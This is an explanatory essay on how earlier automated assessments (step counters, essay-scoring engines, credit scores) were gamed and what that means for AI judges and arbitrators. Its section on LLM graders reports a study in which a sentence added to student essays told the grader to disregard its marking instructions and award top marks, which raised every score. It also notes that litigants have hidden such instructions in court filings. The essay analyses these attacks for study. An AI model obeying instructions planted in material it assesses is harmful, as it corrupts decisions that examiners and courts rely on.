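# How Earlier Automated Assessments Were Gamed, and What That Implies for AI Judges

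## How automated assessment works and what counts as gaming it

Automated assessment uses fixed rules or a trained model to turn information about a person or a document into a score, a rank or a decision. For example, a wellness programme might award points for the steps recorded by a fitness tracker. Some wearers have strapped the tracker to a dog to record steps without walking themselves.

The trick works because the programme is meant to improve health but counts steps. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) start from that gap in *The Algorithm Game*, a law review article on how people respond to being scored. They argue that anyone who hands out something scarce can either treat all applicants alike, by queue or lottery, or sort them by some quality such as skill, need or risk. The United States does the first when it draws diversity visas at random among a country's applicants. Sorting is harder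 because the quality can almost never be observed directly. A lender, for example, wants to know whether an applicant will repay, which hasn't happened yet. Even drunk driving is judged by a breath or blood reading, which is a very close stand-in for impairment but doesn't measure it directly. The assessor therefore picks a proxy, a measurable feature that has gone along with the quality in the past, and applies rules to it.

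Human assessors also rely on proxies, and an interviewer who forms a "holistic" impression is using some he could not list. But two interviewers will judge the same candidate differently, and one interviewer may judge her differently from week to week, whereas a model applies the same rule to everybody. That consistency removes noise, but it also makes the model easier to game systematically.

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, add that scale raises the stakes: fooling one gullible official spoils one decision, but a single model may stand in for hundreds of officials. A human can also catch on. A judge who notices that people now wear suits only to look presentable can stop reading anything into suits, while an unmodified model goes on returning the same result for the same input. (They had scoring models in mind. Large language models, or LLMs, the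 AI systems that read and write ordinary language, are less regular: Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, cites work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which the same model, given the same facts and the same law, often reached different conclusions.)

### Gaming, improvement and falsification

Gaming means changing the things a system measures to get a better result, without a matching change in the quality the assessor cares about. Suppose an insurer estimates health from grocery purchases and gives a discount for a good score. A customer who buys carrots and lets them rot is gaming the estimate. If she eats the carrots and takes up running, her score and her health both rise, which counts as improvement even if her only motive was the discount.

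Plain falsification is different again, because a taxpayer who leaves income off a return changes only his report, not his conduct or circumstances. Bambauer and Zarsky count this as gaming, but there is a practical reason to treat it separately. An assessor can check a false statement against a record, and the law often punishes it, whereas the carrot buyer has told no lie. The boundary is blurry. Putting the tracker on a dog is a false report if the wellness programme assumes the participant is wearing it, but not if the programme only wants steps that really occurred. Bambauer and Zarsky leave that case open. Falsification is most troublesome with self-reported items, which an assessor takes from the person's own answers, because lying there takes almost no effort.

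Gaming can be just as hard to distinguish from improvement, and the two articles nearly contradict each other on this. Bambauer and Zarsky offer an everyday example of gaming in which a would-be home buyer starts using credit cards and dutifully paying them off, which they say does not make her a more responsible debtor. Cofone and Strandburg argue that a person who pays her debts on time because she knows lenders look at it is hardly gaming anything, since she has learned good financial behaviour and is probably a better risk for it. The conduct is nearly the same in both examples, and the disagreement is about whether people who pick up the habit for the sake of the score go on to default less often, which is a factual question.

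### Moves and countermoves

Bambauer and Zarsky sort gaming into a few basic moves, and their example of highway policing shows all of them. Guidelines from the Operation Pipeline project gave American officers an algorithm to apply in their heads when looking for drug couriers. The listed signs were a single key on the ring (which suggests a rented or borrowed car), no passengers, fast-food bags, and an air freshener.

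A drug ring that learns the list can practise avoidance, which means staying out of the assessment, by taking roads the police don't patrol. It can alter what the officers see by telling drivers to clear out the wrappers, add some keys and remove the air freshener. Or it can try obfuscation, which means flooding the assessor with misleading cases until the signal is useless. The ring might send out littered cars that carry no drugs, or pay a petrol station to give every passing driver a free air freshener. In a real case of obfuscation in 2016, more than a million Facebook users checked in at Standing Rock, the site of a pipeline protest, after a rumour that police were using check-ins to identify protesters.

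Alteration matters most for the cases that follow, and it has two forms. In altered conduct, the person actually does something different and the system records it correctly. In altered input, the person manipulates or misreports the record. Volkswagen's emissions software, which produced false readings during inspections, is an example of altered input.

Assessors have countermoves:

- They can disclose less about the model, and make it harder for outsiders to probe it with test cases.
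- They can gather more data, or gather the same data from sources the person does not control.
- They can make the model more complex, add some randomness, or keep changing it.
- They can lean on factors that people cannot easily alter. These need not be inborn: a postcode or an employment history is slow to change as well.

On the highway, police can wait for drug couriers at bridges, which couriers cannot easily avoid, and can bring dogs, because large loads of some drugs smell no matter what the driver does with the wrappers. But American police must document and explain the grounds for every arrest and most searches, so they mostly cannot keep their reasons secret. A court that must give the parties reasons is in a similar position.

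Gaming also takes information, time and money, which people have in unequal amounts. Bambauer and Zarsky expect the wealthy and well educated to game more in general, except where poorer people have more time or stronger motives. They also expect the same behaviour to be seen as shrewd when rich people do it and as cheating when poor people do. Their usual example of socially accepted gaming is the crash course for the SAT, the American college admission test.

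### The sceptical view

Cofone and Strandburg think an assessment can usually survive people knowing how it works. They criticize officials and companies that refuse disclosure (telling the people assessed, or the public, how the result comes about) on the ground that everyone would then game the system. The US tax authority, for instance, keeps secret both the formula that helps it choose returns to audit and the score it gives each taxpayer. Before accepting such a refusal, they would ask how closely the proxy is tied to the real criterion, how easily the person assessed can alter the proxy, and whether altering it leads to a wrong decision.

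A software company's choice of screening criteria illustrates tightness. If the company screens applicants by their subscriptions to computer magazines, it will select people who subscribe, whether or not they know software engineering. If it screens by grades in software engineering courses, the obvious way to get the grades is to learn the subject, and faking a transcript is risky because the company can ask the university for one. A proxy works when it is easy to acquire for people who have the quality it stands for and hard for people who lack it.

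Their worked example for ease of alteration is a hypothetical model for parole decisions. The model takes features such as prior arrests, employment, gang affiliation and behaviour in prison from official records and combines them into a predicted likelihood of rearrest. The authorities use that prediction as a stand-in for what they really fear, a violent crime. Every step in this process is imprecise, but the prisoner can alter very little of it. He has no say in the choice of rearrest as the target, and he is unlikely to break into the database. He can still change his own conduct, but not his past arrests.

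He would also need to know roughly how the model weighs each feature, and might have to change several features together. All of this takes effort, and Cofone and Strandburg's closing summary lists cost-effectiveness as a separate condition. Researchers working in Kenya later accounted for such effort in a scoring formula.

Asking whether behaviour leads to wrong decisions excuses some lies as well as real improvement. Suppose a prisoner is not violent but is likely to be rearrested for a drug offence, and she lies about an addiction so that the model passes her. If the purpose of the policy is to detain only violent people, her lie has led to the right decision. Cofone and Strandburg call this error correction, and concede that not everyone will sympathise. Their argument depends on somebody knowing the right decision independently of the assessment, which rarely happens outside hypothetical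 cases.

They conclude that people can game such systems only in a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. They add that assessors have reason to exaggerate the danger, since secrecy hides weak proxies from critics as well as from gamers. They see no gaming of the open criteria that Canadian banks have used to assess mortgage risk since the 2008 crisis, because those criteria are things like income, employment and liquid assets.

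This is a good reason to doubt the bare claim that a system "will be gamed". But the argument is based on how scoring systems are typically structured, not on a count of cases, and much of its force depends on the assumption that the data comes from records the person did not write. That assumption is false for essays and legal briefs, where the person under assessment, or her lawyer, writes the input word by word.

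### What an AI judge is at present

An AI judge here means an AI system that decides a legal dispute or drafts the decision a human then approves. Most of the tools public courts were trying out in 2026 do neither. In India, a research tool for judges was in pilot testing in July, the law minister told parliament, according to *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026). England's Ministry of Justice planned to test AI in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases, for analysing case material, doing legal research and spotting cases that are ready for trial, according to *England* in Scottish Legal News. California judges have been testing an assistant too, and litigants won't know whether it is reviewing their case, according to the headline of Mihalovich and Johnson's report (2026), *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial*.

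Germany goes a little further. Suttle reports that IBM is working with regional courts there on systems for tasks ranging from case management to drafting judgments. He also cites research from Northwestern University suggesting that 60% of US judges use AI tools in their judicial work, though this can include anything from running a search to writing a draft.

The definition fits private arbitration best. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit that runs dispute resolution outside the courts, opened its AI Arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. It trained the system on its own past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples, according to its announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025).

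The service has since opened to commercial cases too. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes how a case runs. Both parties must opt in. They submit statements, evidence and legal authority. The AI summarises these, and the parties correct the summaries or comment on them. The AI then analyses the key issues, a human arbitrator reviews the analysis and gives feedback, and the AI drafts an award. The arbitrator revises the draft as needed and issues the final award. The parties never see the AI's analysis or its draft.

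How much the human decides is disputed, partly because the Association describes the process inconsistently. It says on its page that the AI "does not make case decisions on its own", but the governing rules are called the AI Led Arbitration Rules, and Suttle quotes its chief technology officer as saying that the concept is "to let the AI lead", with a human there to review and validate. The page advertises cost savings of 35–45% but doesn't report how often arbitrators change the draft, which would help show how much they decide. Who formally makes the decision matters less for gaming than it might seem, because if arbitrators mostly approve the drafts they get, a party who sways the draft also sways the award.

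The American Arbitration Association (2026) also sells the Resolution Simulator, which it launched in March. A party can use it on its own to get a simulated decision that uses the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator.

At least one company offers arbitration without a human arbitrator. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) promote their own product, Arbitrus.ai, as fully automated private arbitration for a flat $10,000. Their evidence that it performs as well as human arbitrators is a set of 100 hypothetical scenarios.

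The law may not allow arbitrators to rely on AI everywhere. A Quebec court has annulled an award that appeared to be largely AI-drafted. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone would detect such reliance when the text contains no obvious errors. In the United States, Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) describes an open question about how much automation the century-old federal arbitration statute permits.

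None of these systems has a long record of people trying to game it, but older kinds of automated assessment do. The same questions apply to each of the older kinds: what the assessor measured, who could change it, who sold help with changing it, how the assessor responded, and what happened then. In the case of the step counter, the programme measured steps, and wearers could change the count by attaching the device to a pet. Help was practically free, since a Wall Street Journal headline cited by Bambauer and Zarsky recommended a puppy or a power drill. Manufacturers responded by making their pedometers better at telling a human stride from other motion, and the new devices also made fewer mistakes about people who had never tried to cheat.

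## Essay-scoring software and computer-generated nonsense

Ellis Batten Page, who developed the first essay-scoring software in the 1960s, was open about its reliance on proxies, which he called "proxes". For example, a computer could estimate how aptly a student chose words by calculating the share that aren't on a list of common words. Les Perelman, who directed writing programmes at Tulane University and MIT for thirty years, argues in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) that commercial engines have hardly moved beyond Page's scheme. Much of what outsiders know about fooling these engines comes from Perelman's long dispute with the maker of one of them.

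### How e-rater scores an essay

That engine is e-rater, owned by Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an American admission test for graduate study. ETS has used e-rater since 1999, according to *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006).

E-rater begins by measuring features of the text. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, list them. They include errors of grammar, usage and mechanics, the variety of the sentences, the length and rarity of the words, and two measures called organisation and development. Those two names suggest a judgment about the argument, but Perelman explains that e-rater derives them from the number of segments in the essay (roughly, its paragraphs) and their average length. The engine then combines the features in a weighted sum:

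score = b₀ + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + … + bₙfₙ

Each f is a measured feature, and each b after the constant b₀ is the weight on that feature. A linear regression on essays that human markers have already scored finds the weights that bring the sum as close as possible to the human marks. In the version ETS ran in 2014, none of the features measured whether the essay made sense.

A regression will use any feature that helps predict the marks, whether or not it makes writing good. Ben-Simon and Bennett's *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring* criticised choosing features this way because it gave engines features that were ideal for predicting the scores of one particular group of readers but usually had no well-argued link to good writing.

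Before an engine marks real exams, its developers compare its scores with human ratings until the agreement is acceptable, as Barkaoui and Woodworth describe. Nobody expects a perfect match, because human markers disagree among themselves. Attali and Burstein note that the most common kind of validation study tests whether the machine agrees with a human about as well as two humans agree with each other, and it typically does.

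### Why agreement on honest essays proves little

People who write well under time pressure also tend to write more and use more rare words, so both length and rare words predict the mark a human grader gives. But a candidate can add length or rare words without writing any better.

A validation study won't expose this weakness, because nearly everybody in the sample used long words without trying to trick the engine. If one essay in a thousand is nonsense that deserves a 1 and gets a 5, the engine's average error rises by at most 0.004 of a point, which nobody would notice. High agreement is therefore almost no evidence about candidates who try to exploit the features, though it is good evidence about the rest.

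In 2001, Powers and colleagues tested whether the essay-scoring program e-rater could be exploited, as Cahill and colleagues recount. They invited experts in writing and in language processing to write essays that would score higher or lower than they deserved. Raising a score turned out to be easier than lowering one, and repeating the same paragraphs over and over was enough to raise it.

### The BABEL experiment

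Perelman had also fooled scoring engines by hand. According to his *BABEL Generator*, defenders of the software replied that an expert writer could do this but a student couldn't. He decided to try with another computer program, since it would be less intelligent than any student.

In 2014 he built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, with three undergraduates, Louis Sobel and Damien Jiang of MIT and Milo Beckman of Harvard. They met once a week and had it working in four weeks. The user types in one to three keywords, and BABEL returns an essay of about 500 words with tidy paragraphs, transition phrases and many long, rare words, some of them loosely related to the keywords. It builds on the Dada Engine, an older program that produces random text from grammatical rules. The sentences are mostly grammatical but meaningless, such as "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous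 to happenstance?"

The team tried BABEL on the four engines they could get access to:

- e-rater
- MY Access!, a classroom version of Vantage's IntelliMetric
- LightSide
- EASE, which MIT developed for the online course provider edX

All four programs gave the gibberish high scores. On MY Access!, an essay generated from the single keyword "privacy" got 5.4 out of 6. The National Education Policy Center's *No, Software Still Can't Grade Student Essays* quotes the essay's claim that "Humankind will always subjugate privateness." The team couldn't test Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor because a Pearson executive had refused Perelman access in 2012, saying Perelman wanted to show why it didn't work.

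The fullest results are for e-rater. Perelman paid to use a practice website where e-rater marks the two GRE essay tasks, one arguing a position and one analysing somebody else's argument. Of 38 BABEL essays that received a normal score, 16 got a 6, the maximum, 18 got a 5 and four got a 4. Those four were the shortest, all under 540 words. Fourteen of the 16 essays that got a 6 had between 950 and 999 words, close to the site's limit of 1,000. Perelman had reached that length by generating two essays from the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together. Another essay, with 1,071 words, got a zero and a warning that it was too long to score accurately.

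The practice site scores essays with the engine alone, whereas the real GRE also uses a human reader, so none of these essays would have earned a 6 in the exam. The attack required little inside knowledge. The team took most of their design from ETS's own published account of e-rater's features, yet the essays also did well on the other three engines, which suggests that all four relied on similar proxies.

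### The detector ETS built

Cahill and Flor worked at ETS, and Chodorow at Hunter College in New York. They started by repeating Perelman's experiment on a much larger scale, with more than 100,000 BABEL essays answering 100 questions from five exam tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. Scores from a 2016 version, which had new features for coherence and grammaticality, were noticeably lower on three of the tasks, barely different on a fourth and the same on the fifth. The researchers conceded that the scores were still much higher than the essays deserved.

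They then trained a separate model to recognise BABEL essays from the features e-rater already computed. The model was a random forest, which classifies each essay by a vote among many decision trees. They trained it on 80% of a collection of BABEL essays and genuine essays with similar e-rater scores, and tested it on the rest. It correctly classified all 41,260 test essays, of which 21,851 were from BABEL and 19,409 were genuine.

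The fake essays were easy to tell from genuine ones because BABEL's writing is so exaggerated. On e-rater's measure of sophisticated vocabulary, the values for the two groups didn't overlap, so e-rater had been giving credit for vocabulary unlike anything honest candidates produce. It scores essays with a weighted sum of such measures, which includes no check on whether a real person would write that way.

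Cahill and colleagues also ran the detector on 434,656 essays from real exams to see how often it would flag genuine essays. It flagged 90, or about one in 4,800. (Their abstract gives 76, which is the count for one of the five tasks.) Human markers had judged 58 of the 90 unscorable, given 31 the lowest mark, and given the last one a 2. In a high-stakes exam, a flag only sends the essay to another human, so a false alarm does little harm.

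They knew that a detector for one program wouldn't generalise, so they also tried a broader measure. They represented each word as a list of numbers derived from how people use it, then averaged the similarity of every pair of content words in an essay. On four tasks, the most coherent BABEL essays were only about as coherent as the least coherent genuine ones. On the fifth, where candidates summarise two sources, the two groups overlapped considerably.

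### Perelman's rejoinder

Perelman replied that ETS had solved a problem nobody had. Candidates can't run BABEL in an exam room, but they can memorise long words and pad their sentences, which the detector doesn't address. ETS also didn't fix the underlying scores. The newer e-rater still gave a 5 to about three quarters of the BABEL essays for the teacher-training test and to almost all of those for one English-proficiency task. The flag keeps those scores from counting, but e-rater still uses the proxies that produced them.

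Cahill and colleagues agreed with more of this than the tone of the exchange suggests. They wrote that no student was likely to produce such text in an exam, that BABEL was only one gaming strategy, and that essays with a little nonsense mixed in might be harder to catch. The two sides disagree mainly about how much a student could gain by using the same tricks in moderation. ETS could point to a 2014 experiment by Bejar and colleagues, who replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms and found that 80 to 90% of the scores didn't change. Perelman objected that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words. A coached candidate would probably write something between an essay with ten swapped words and total gibberish, and neither experiment covers that range.

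The campaign against machine marking also affected policy in Australia, which had planned to have software mark the writing in its national school tests by 2020. Perelman helped persuade the country's education ministers to postpone the plan indefinitely.

### What pupils and candidates did

The simplest scoring software was easy to game. In 2020 a boy in his first week of junior high school got 50 out of 100 for a history assignment that Edgenuity, an online learning platform, had marked within seconds. His mother, Dana Simmons, a history professor, worked out the system by trial and error. From then on he got full marks by writing two full sentences followed by a string of every keyword that might apply, according to The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm*. Edgenuity's website said that answers to such questions scored zero if they contained no keywords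 and 100% if they contained at least one. Other pupils copied the question into the answer box, as Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* records. More than 20,000 American schools were using the platform at the time, though short answers made up only a small part of the work.

Pupils have gamed proper essay-scoring engines too. In Utah, software alone marked most of the essays in the state tests, and Cyndee Carter, a state assessment official, described some of the results in KQED's *More States Opting to Robo-Grade Student Essays by Computer*. One pupil got a good score for a page filled with the letter "b". Others wrote one good paragraph and copied it four times, a trick that had worked on e-rater in 2001. Programmers changed the code after each discovery. *Essay Grading Goes Digital* (Manzo, 2017) reports that seventh-graders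 in a Californian class called it "schmoozing" when they put in phrases the software rewarded. These are anecdotes, and nobody measured how many pupils tried such tricks or how much they gained.

Orion Taraban, who ran a GRE tutoring company in San Francisco, told KQED that he trained students to invent evidence by picking a year, a professor's name and a university, then making up a study that proved their point. His students often scored well with it. Nitin Madnani of ETS admitted that ETS saw a lot of this and wasn't much troubled, since the exam tests English writing and a human reader with two minutes per essay wouldn't check the facts either. He also said that a candidate who manages to include everything the engine measures is simply writing well. That defence depends on what the test is for, and it wouldn't work in a court, where invented evidence is about the worst thing a party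 can submit.

The best-documented case is the Pearson Test of English (PTE), a test for university admission and visas that software has marked since 2009. Some candidates memorise a template essay and fill in the topic on the day. Test-preparation firms and social media influencers hand out these templates, which supply advanced vocabulary and linking phrases that count towards the score. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) explains that in 2022 Pearson added a detector that compares each essay with known templates and sets the score to zero if the match is strong enough.

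Pearson set the detector to avoid false accusations, which meant that it missed many templated essays. In *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested such a model on 106 essays, 55 of which human experts had marked as heavily templated. It caught 32 of the 55 and flagged none of the others.

In live use, the detection rate jumped with each new release, then sank for months as candidates moved to new templates and forum users announced that the "algorithm had changed". Pearson responded by searching the web for new templates and using software to look for suspiciously similar passages across large numbers of essays. Samant and colleagues withheld the rates and dates as trade secrets, so outsiders can't tell how much gaming remains. They did notice that online videos increasingly warned candidates that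 a template alone wouldn't get a high score and that they had to address the question in correct English. If candidates follow that advice, some are now improving their writing instead of gaming the test.

### What a second, human marker prevents

A trained reader and e-rater each score every GRE essay. If the two scores are close, ETS averages them. If they aren't, a second human reads the essay and the final score is the average of the two human marks. A BABEL essay would fail under this rule, since the first reader would give it the bottom mark and e-rater's 5 or 6 would not count.

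Mild inflation by the machine can still raise the final score. If the machine's score is half a point too high but close enough to the human one, it adds a quarter of a point to the average. There is some sign that this happened. ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human markers did. They suggested that coaching schools there might be teaching candidates to memorise long passages, which a human may recognise as slightly off topic. Perelman thinks that e-rater's failure to catch many errors with "a" and "the" may also contribute to the gap.

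Teachers who can review a program's marks may not do so. Edgenuity let teachers review every mark, but pupils said their teachers didn't appear to be doing it. The Californian seventh-graders, by contrast, soon found out that their teacher was reading their essays too.

Human readers also need to have seen a trick before to recognize it. At Brooklyn College in the early 1980s, markers noticed a batch of papers that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph by paragraph. They could see the pattern because they had the batch in front of them. Samant and colleagues found that a marker who meets a template for the first time often gives the candidate the benefit of the doubt. Even two trained Pearson raters agreed only about 80% of the time on whether a response was gamed. Software has an advantage in spotting templates because it can compare thousands of essays,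 and for some tasks Pearson now passes the software's findings to the human markers.

Pearson has steadily increased its use of human marking. Pearson (2025) announced that human experts would work alongside the software to detect copied responses from August 2025. Under the new rules, both humans and the software mark the content of seven of the 22 question types, including the essay, and a second human decides when their scores differ, according to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*.

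### LLM graders

An LLM can apply marking criteria such as whether the argument is convincing, so a grader built on one needn't depend on counting long words. Some LLM graders match human markers very closely. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026) had models mark a computer vision exam taken by 570 students. The best setup was off by 1.64 points out of 35 on average, while two human graders differed from each other by 2.61.

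Yet agreement can mislead here as well. When Habibullah and colleagues added a short preamble telling the model to grade strictly, 14 of 17 open-weight models had average errors of at least eight points, and three of those stopped grading altogether. Two sentences about withholding credit caused the failures. No student had tried to game the grader, but a good agreement figure evidently holds only for the exact instructions used to measure it.

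A candidate can also put instructions in an essay. An LLM grader typically receives the marking scheme and the essay as one continuous text, and it may treat a command in the essay as if the examiner had written it. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, using 100 essays by Estonian ninth-graders from a trial exam. They added one sentence to each essay, telling the grader to disregard its marking instructions and give the top score. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, marked nine aspects of each essay separately on a scale of 0 to 3. The added sentence raised the total by an average of 6.43 points out of 27. Every essay's score rose, by between 2 and 16 points.

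Karjus and colleagues call this a small, unsystematic investigation. They used a single model, now an old one, and a prompt with no protection. They expect that a warning in the prompt would help and that a human reader would probably catch the added sentence. But some litigants have put such instructions in court filings in a form that human readers can't see.

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) reported a much more reassuring result. Its grader, the open-weight model Qwen 2.5-72B, rejected over 90% of manipulative submissions. In some of the cases that got through, the model treated a boast about the answer's quality as the student's own comment and gave partial credit. In others, the submission contained almost nothing to mark, and the model filled in a correct answer from the reference solution in its prompt.

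The experiments differed too much to show that Qwen resists manipulation and GPT-4.1 doesn't. Deng and colleagues used short science questions with a reference answer and replaced the student's answer with the manipulative text, so the grader only had to notice that the question had gone unanswered. In the Estonian test, the instruction was added to a genuine essay, so the grader had real merits to assess and could inflate them. A litigant would likewise add the instruction to a genuine brief. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) leaves testing such attacks for future work.

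Karjus and colleagues also tested essays that used no trick. They gave GPT-4.1 the public marking criteria, rewritten as advice, and had it write 20 essays for the twelfth-grade exam. GPT-4.1 then marked the essays and gave 19 of them the full 27 points. The same grader had given real students 18.2 on average, and human markers had given them about 14. The essays may have been that good, or the model may have been generous to text written to its own criteria. The study reports no human marks for the 20 essays, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

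## Credit scores and borrowed payment histories

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt. American lenders check one when somebody applies for a loan. They usually use a FICO score, which the Fair Isaac Corporation (now FICO) launched in 1989, or a VantageScore, which dates from 2006. Both are designed to predict whether a borrower will be at least 90 days late on a payment within the next two years. *Credit Scores* (2024) found that when one borrower later defaulted and another didn't, the score ranked the defaulter as riskier about 85% of the time. A machine-learning model using the same data did so about 91% of the time. The scores perform worse for young, low-income and minority borrowers.

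Nearly all the data comes from lenders. For each account, they tell credit bureaus such as TransUnion when it opened, what its limit is, how much the holder owes, and whether any payments were late. The bureaus add debts that have gone to collection agencies, public records such as bankruptcies, and a log of the lenders who have asked to see the file.

A borrower, unlike someone sitting an essay exam, writes none of the input to her credit score. She could still game the score by getting someone else's accurate payment record added to her file. By Cofone and Strandburg's reasoning, the score should be hard to game because she would have to tamper with a database or change how she handles money, but this method required neither.

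### How an authorized user inherits a history

An authorized user can use someone else's credit card but doesn't owe the debt. Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) explain in *Credit Where None is Due?*, a Federal Reserve study, that the account's full history goes onto the user's credit record no matter when the user was added. If a mother who has paid her card on time for fifteen years adds her daughter to it, the daughter's credit record gains fifteen years of on-time payments.

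In 2007 companies began selling this effect to strangers. A customer paid a fee, and the company found a card holder with a good record who would add her to the account for a share of the money. The customer got neither the card nor its number, so she couldn't spend anything. Joining an account only to improve one's credit record became known as piggybacking. It required no false entries, because the customer really was an authorized user and the holder really had paid the bills. Avery and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Fitch Ratings, a credit-rating agency, that found authorized-user accounts on the files of mortgage borrowers who had defaulted despite high FICO scores.

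Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, made it hard to adopt the obvious countermeasure, which was to stop counting such accounts. Women had complained that they couldn't get credit because lenders reported couples' shared accounts in the husband's name alone. Since 1975, a lender that reports an account to the credit bureaus has had to include a spouse who is an authorized user on it. When a lender assesses an applicant, it must also consider any available history of her spouse's accounts that she is allowed to use.

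The rule protects only spouses, but card issuers generally reported authorized users without marking which ones were married to the cardholder, and Regulation B allows that. A scoring model therefore had no direct way to count spouses while excluding the rental companies' customers.

This was not an absolute bar, since VantageScore left authorized-user accounts out altogether. The duty to consider a spouse's accounts falls on the lender, who could presumably look at them separately, although that would lose some of the convenience of an automated score. Issuers could also have dealt with the problem at its source by starting to mark spouses in their reports, but FICO couldn't do that for them. The law can also limit a court's choice of countermeasures.

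### What a rented account could do to a score

Avery and colleagues estimated how much a customer's score could rise with a borrowed payment history. They used a national sample of about 300,000 TransUnion records from June 2003, updated in December 2004 to show who had since fallen behind on payments. Of these, 232,467 held enough information to score, and all belonged to people with at least one account of their own. The researchers couldn't get a commercial scoring model, so they used one that Federal Reserve staff had built by imitating the industry's methods. Its scores are percentiles from 0 to 100 rather than FICO points, so someone who gains ten points has overtaken a tenth of the population.

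About 35% of the people in the sample were already authorized users on some account. Those accounts raised their scores by half a point on average, and the median effect was zero. But these were ordinary accounts, and a company renting out accounts would offer better ones. So Avery and colleagues added an imaginary card to every record in the sample. The card dated from March 1987 and had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments.

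Scores rose by 6.9 points on average, but the gain depended heavily on where a person started:

| Starting score (percentile) | Average change in points |
|---|---|
| 0 | +7.0 |
| 6 | +10.2 |
| 24 | +4.5 |
| 43 | +12.7 |
| 61 | +10.5 |
| 80 | +4.6 |
| 100 | −1.5 |

People with short histories gained most. Those whose oldest account was less than two years old started at 37.9 on average and gained 22.4 points. People with thin files, meaning two or fewer accounts of their own, rose from an average of 44.6 to 64.0. Adding one excellent account to a file with only one or two changes the score a lot. Both groups' starting averages are close to the peak in the middle of the table, so these groups probably account for much of that peak.

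Lenders sort borrowers into bands, so Avery and colleagues also counted how many people moved up a band. The imaginary card lifted more than a quarter of the sample's 56,000 subprime borrowers to near-prime, and over a third of near-prime borrowers to prime. Among subprime borrowers with thin files, nearly half reached near-prime and another 3.6% reached prime. The card helped much less when borrowers had a record of missed payments. Of the subprime borrowers with two or more delinquencies in the past two years, only 7.9% reached near-prime.

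Piggybacking therefore worked better for people with little credit history than for people with a bad one, although Kiplinger's *Sharing Your Credit History With a Child* described the buyers as people with poor credit.

These figures are close to an upper limit, because the imaginary card was about as good as any a customer could hope to rent. A real card might help less, and it would lower the customer's score if the holder stopped paying. Avery and colleagues did not try to count the renters, and thought that identifying them from bureau data would be "difficult if not impossible".

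### What dropping the data would cost

They then rebuilt the scoring model without any authorized-user accounts to test this blunt countermeasure. Authorized users' scores fell by only 0.3 points on average, but those with thin files lost 5.2 points and those with short histories lost 4.4.

The new model was also very slightly worse at prediction. One measure of a scoring model is the percentage of bad accounts that fall below a cut-off score minus the percentage of good accounts that do, taken at the cut-off where the difference is largest. It fell from 57.1 with authorized-user accounts to 57.0 without them, and a second measure fell from 2.52 to 2.51. The loss was generally larger among people with thin or short credit histories, for whom the model had little other data.

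Avery and colleagues suggest that a card holder's payments help to predict an authorized user's because the authorized user may manage the household's money or be able to count on the card holder for support. Neither applies to a stranger who paid a fee. Their records date from 2003, four years before the rental companies appeared, so they measured the predictive value of authorized-user accounts when almost all of them were genuine. E-rater's agreement with human markers had the same limitation, because it was measured on honest essays.

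The averages suggest that FICO could have stopped counting authorized-user accounts with little harm to lenders. Most of the harm would have fallen on authorized users with few accounts of their own. By then, wives depended less on the rule than they had in the 1970s. Married women in the sample had an average of 16.69 accounts of their own, compared with 16.72 for married men. Avery and colleagues think this similarity may reflect the success of the 1974 Act.

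### FICO's reversal and the case against RCA

FICO at first planned to stop counting authorized-user accounts from September 2007, and Kiplinger warned parents that adding a child to a card would soon do nothing for the child's score. The change was delayed, and that November the Washington Post called the delay a reprieve for "piggybackers" in a headline that Avery and colleagues cite.

In 2008 the company announced in *Fair Isaac Innovation Will Restore Authorized User Accounts* that the new version of the score, FICO 08, would count the accounts after all, with a "patent-pending" technique to reduce the effect of tampering. It said it was keeping them because the law required lenders to consider spouses' shared accounts and because, by its estimate, more than 50 million Americans were legitimate authorized users.

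FICO didn't say how the technique worked. Avery and colleagues describe the revised score as putting less weight on authorized-user accounts, whereas FICO said that spouses and other genuine users would still benefit, which implies some way of telling them from renters. A shared address is one plausible clue, but that is a guess. Secrecy makes the technique harder to game, because a rental company that knew the clues could match customers with card holders so that the customers looked like genuine users. But it also prevents outsiders from checking how many renters get through, or how many genuine users lose points because their accounts look rented.

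Over a decade later, Blumenfeld (2019) wrote in *Authorized User Marketplaces* that buying authorized-user accounts was still one of the most common ways to inflate a score. Blumenfeld co-founded SentiLink, which sells fraud detection to lenders and so benefits if the problem looks serious. The fact that sellers stayed in business also doesn't prove that FICO's filter failed, because customers may keep paying for something that no longer works.

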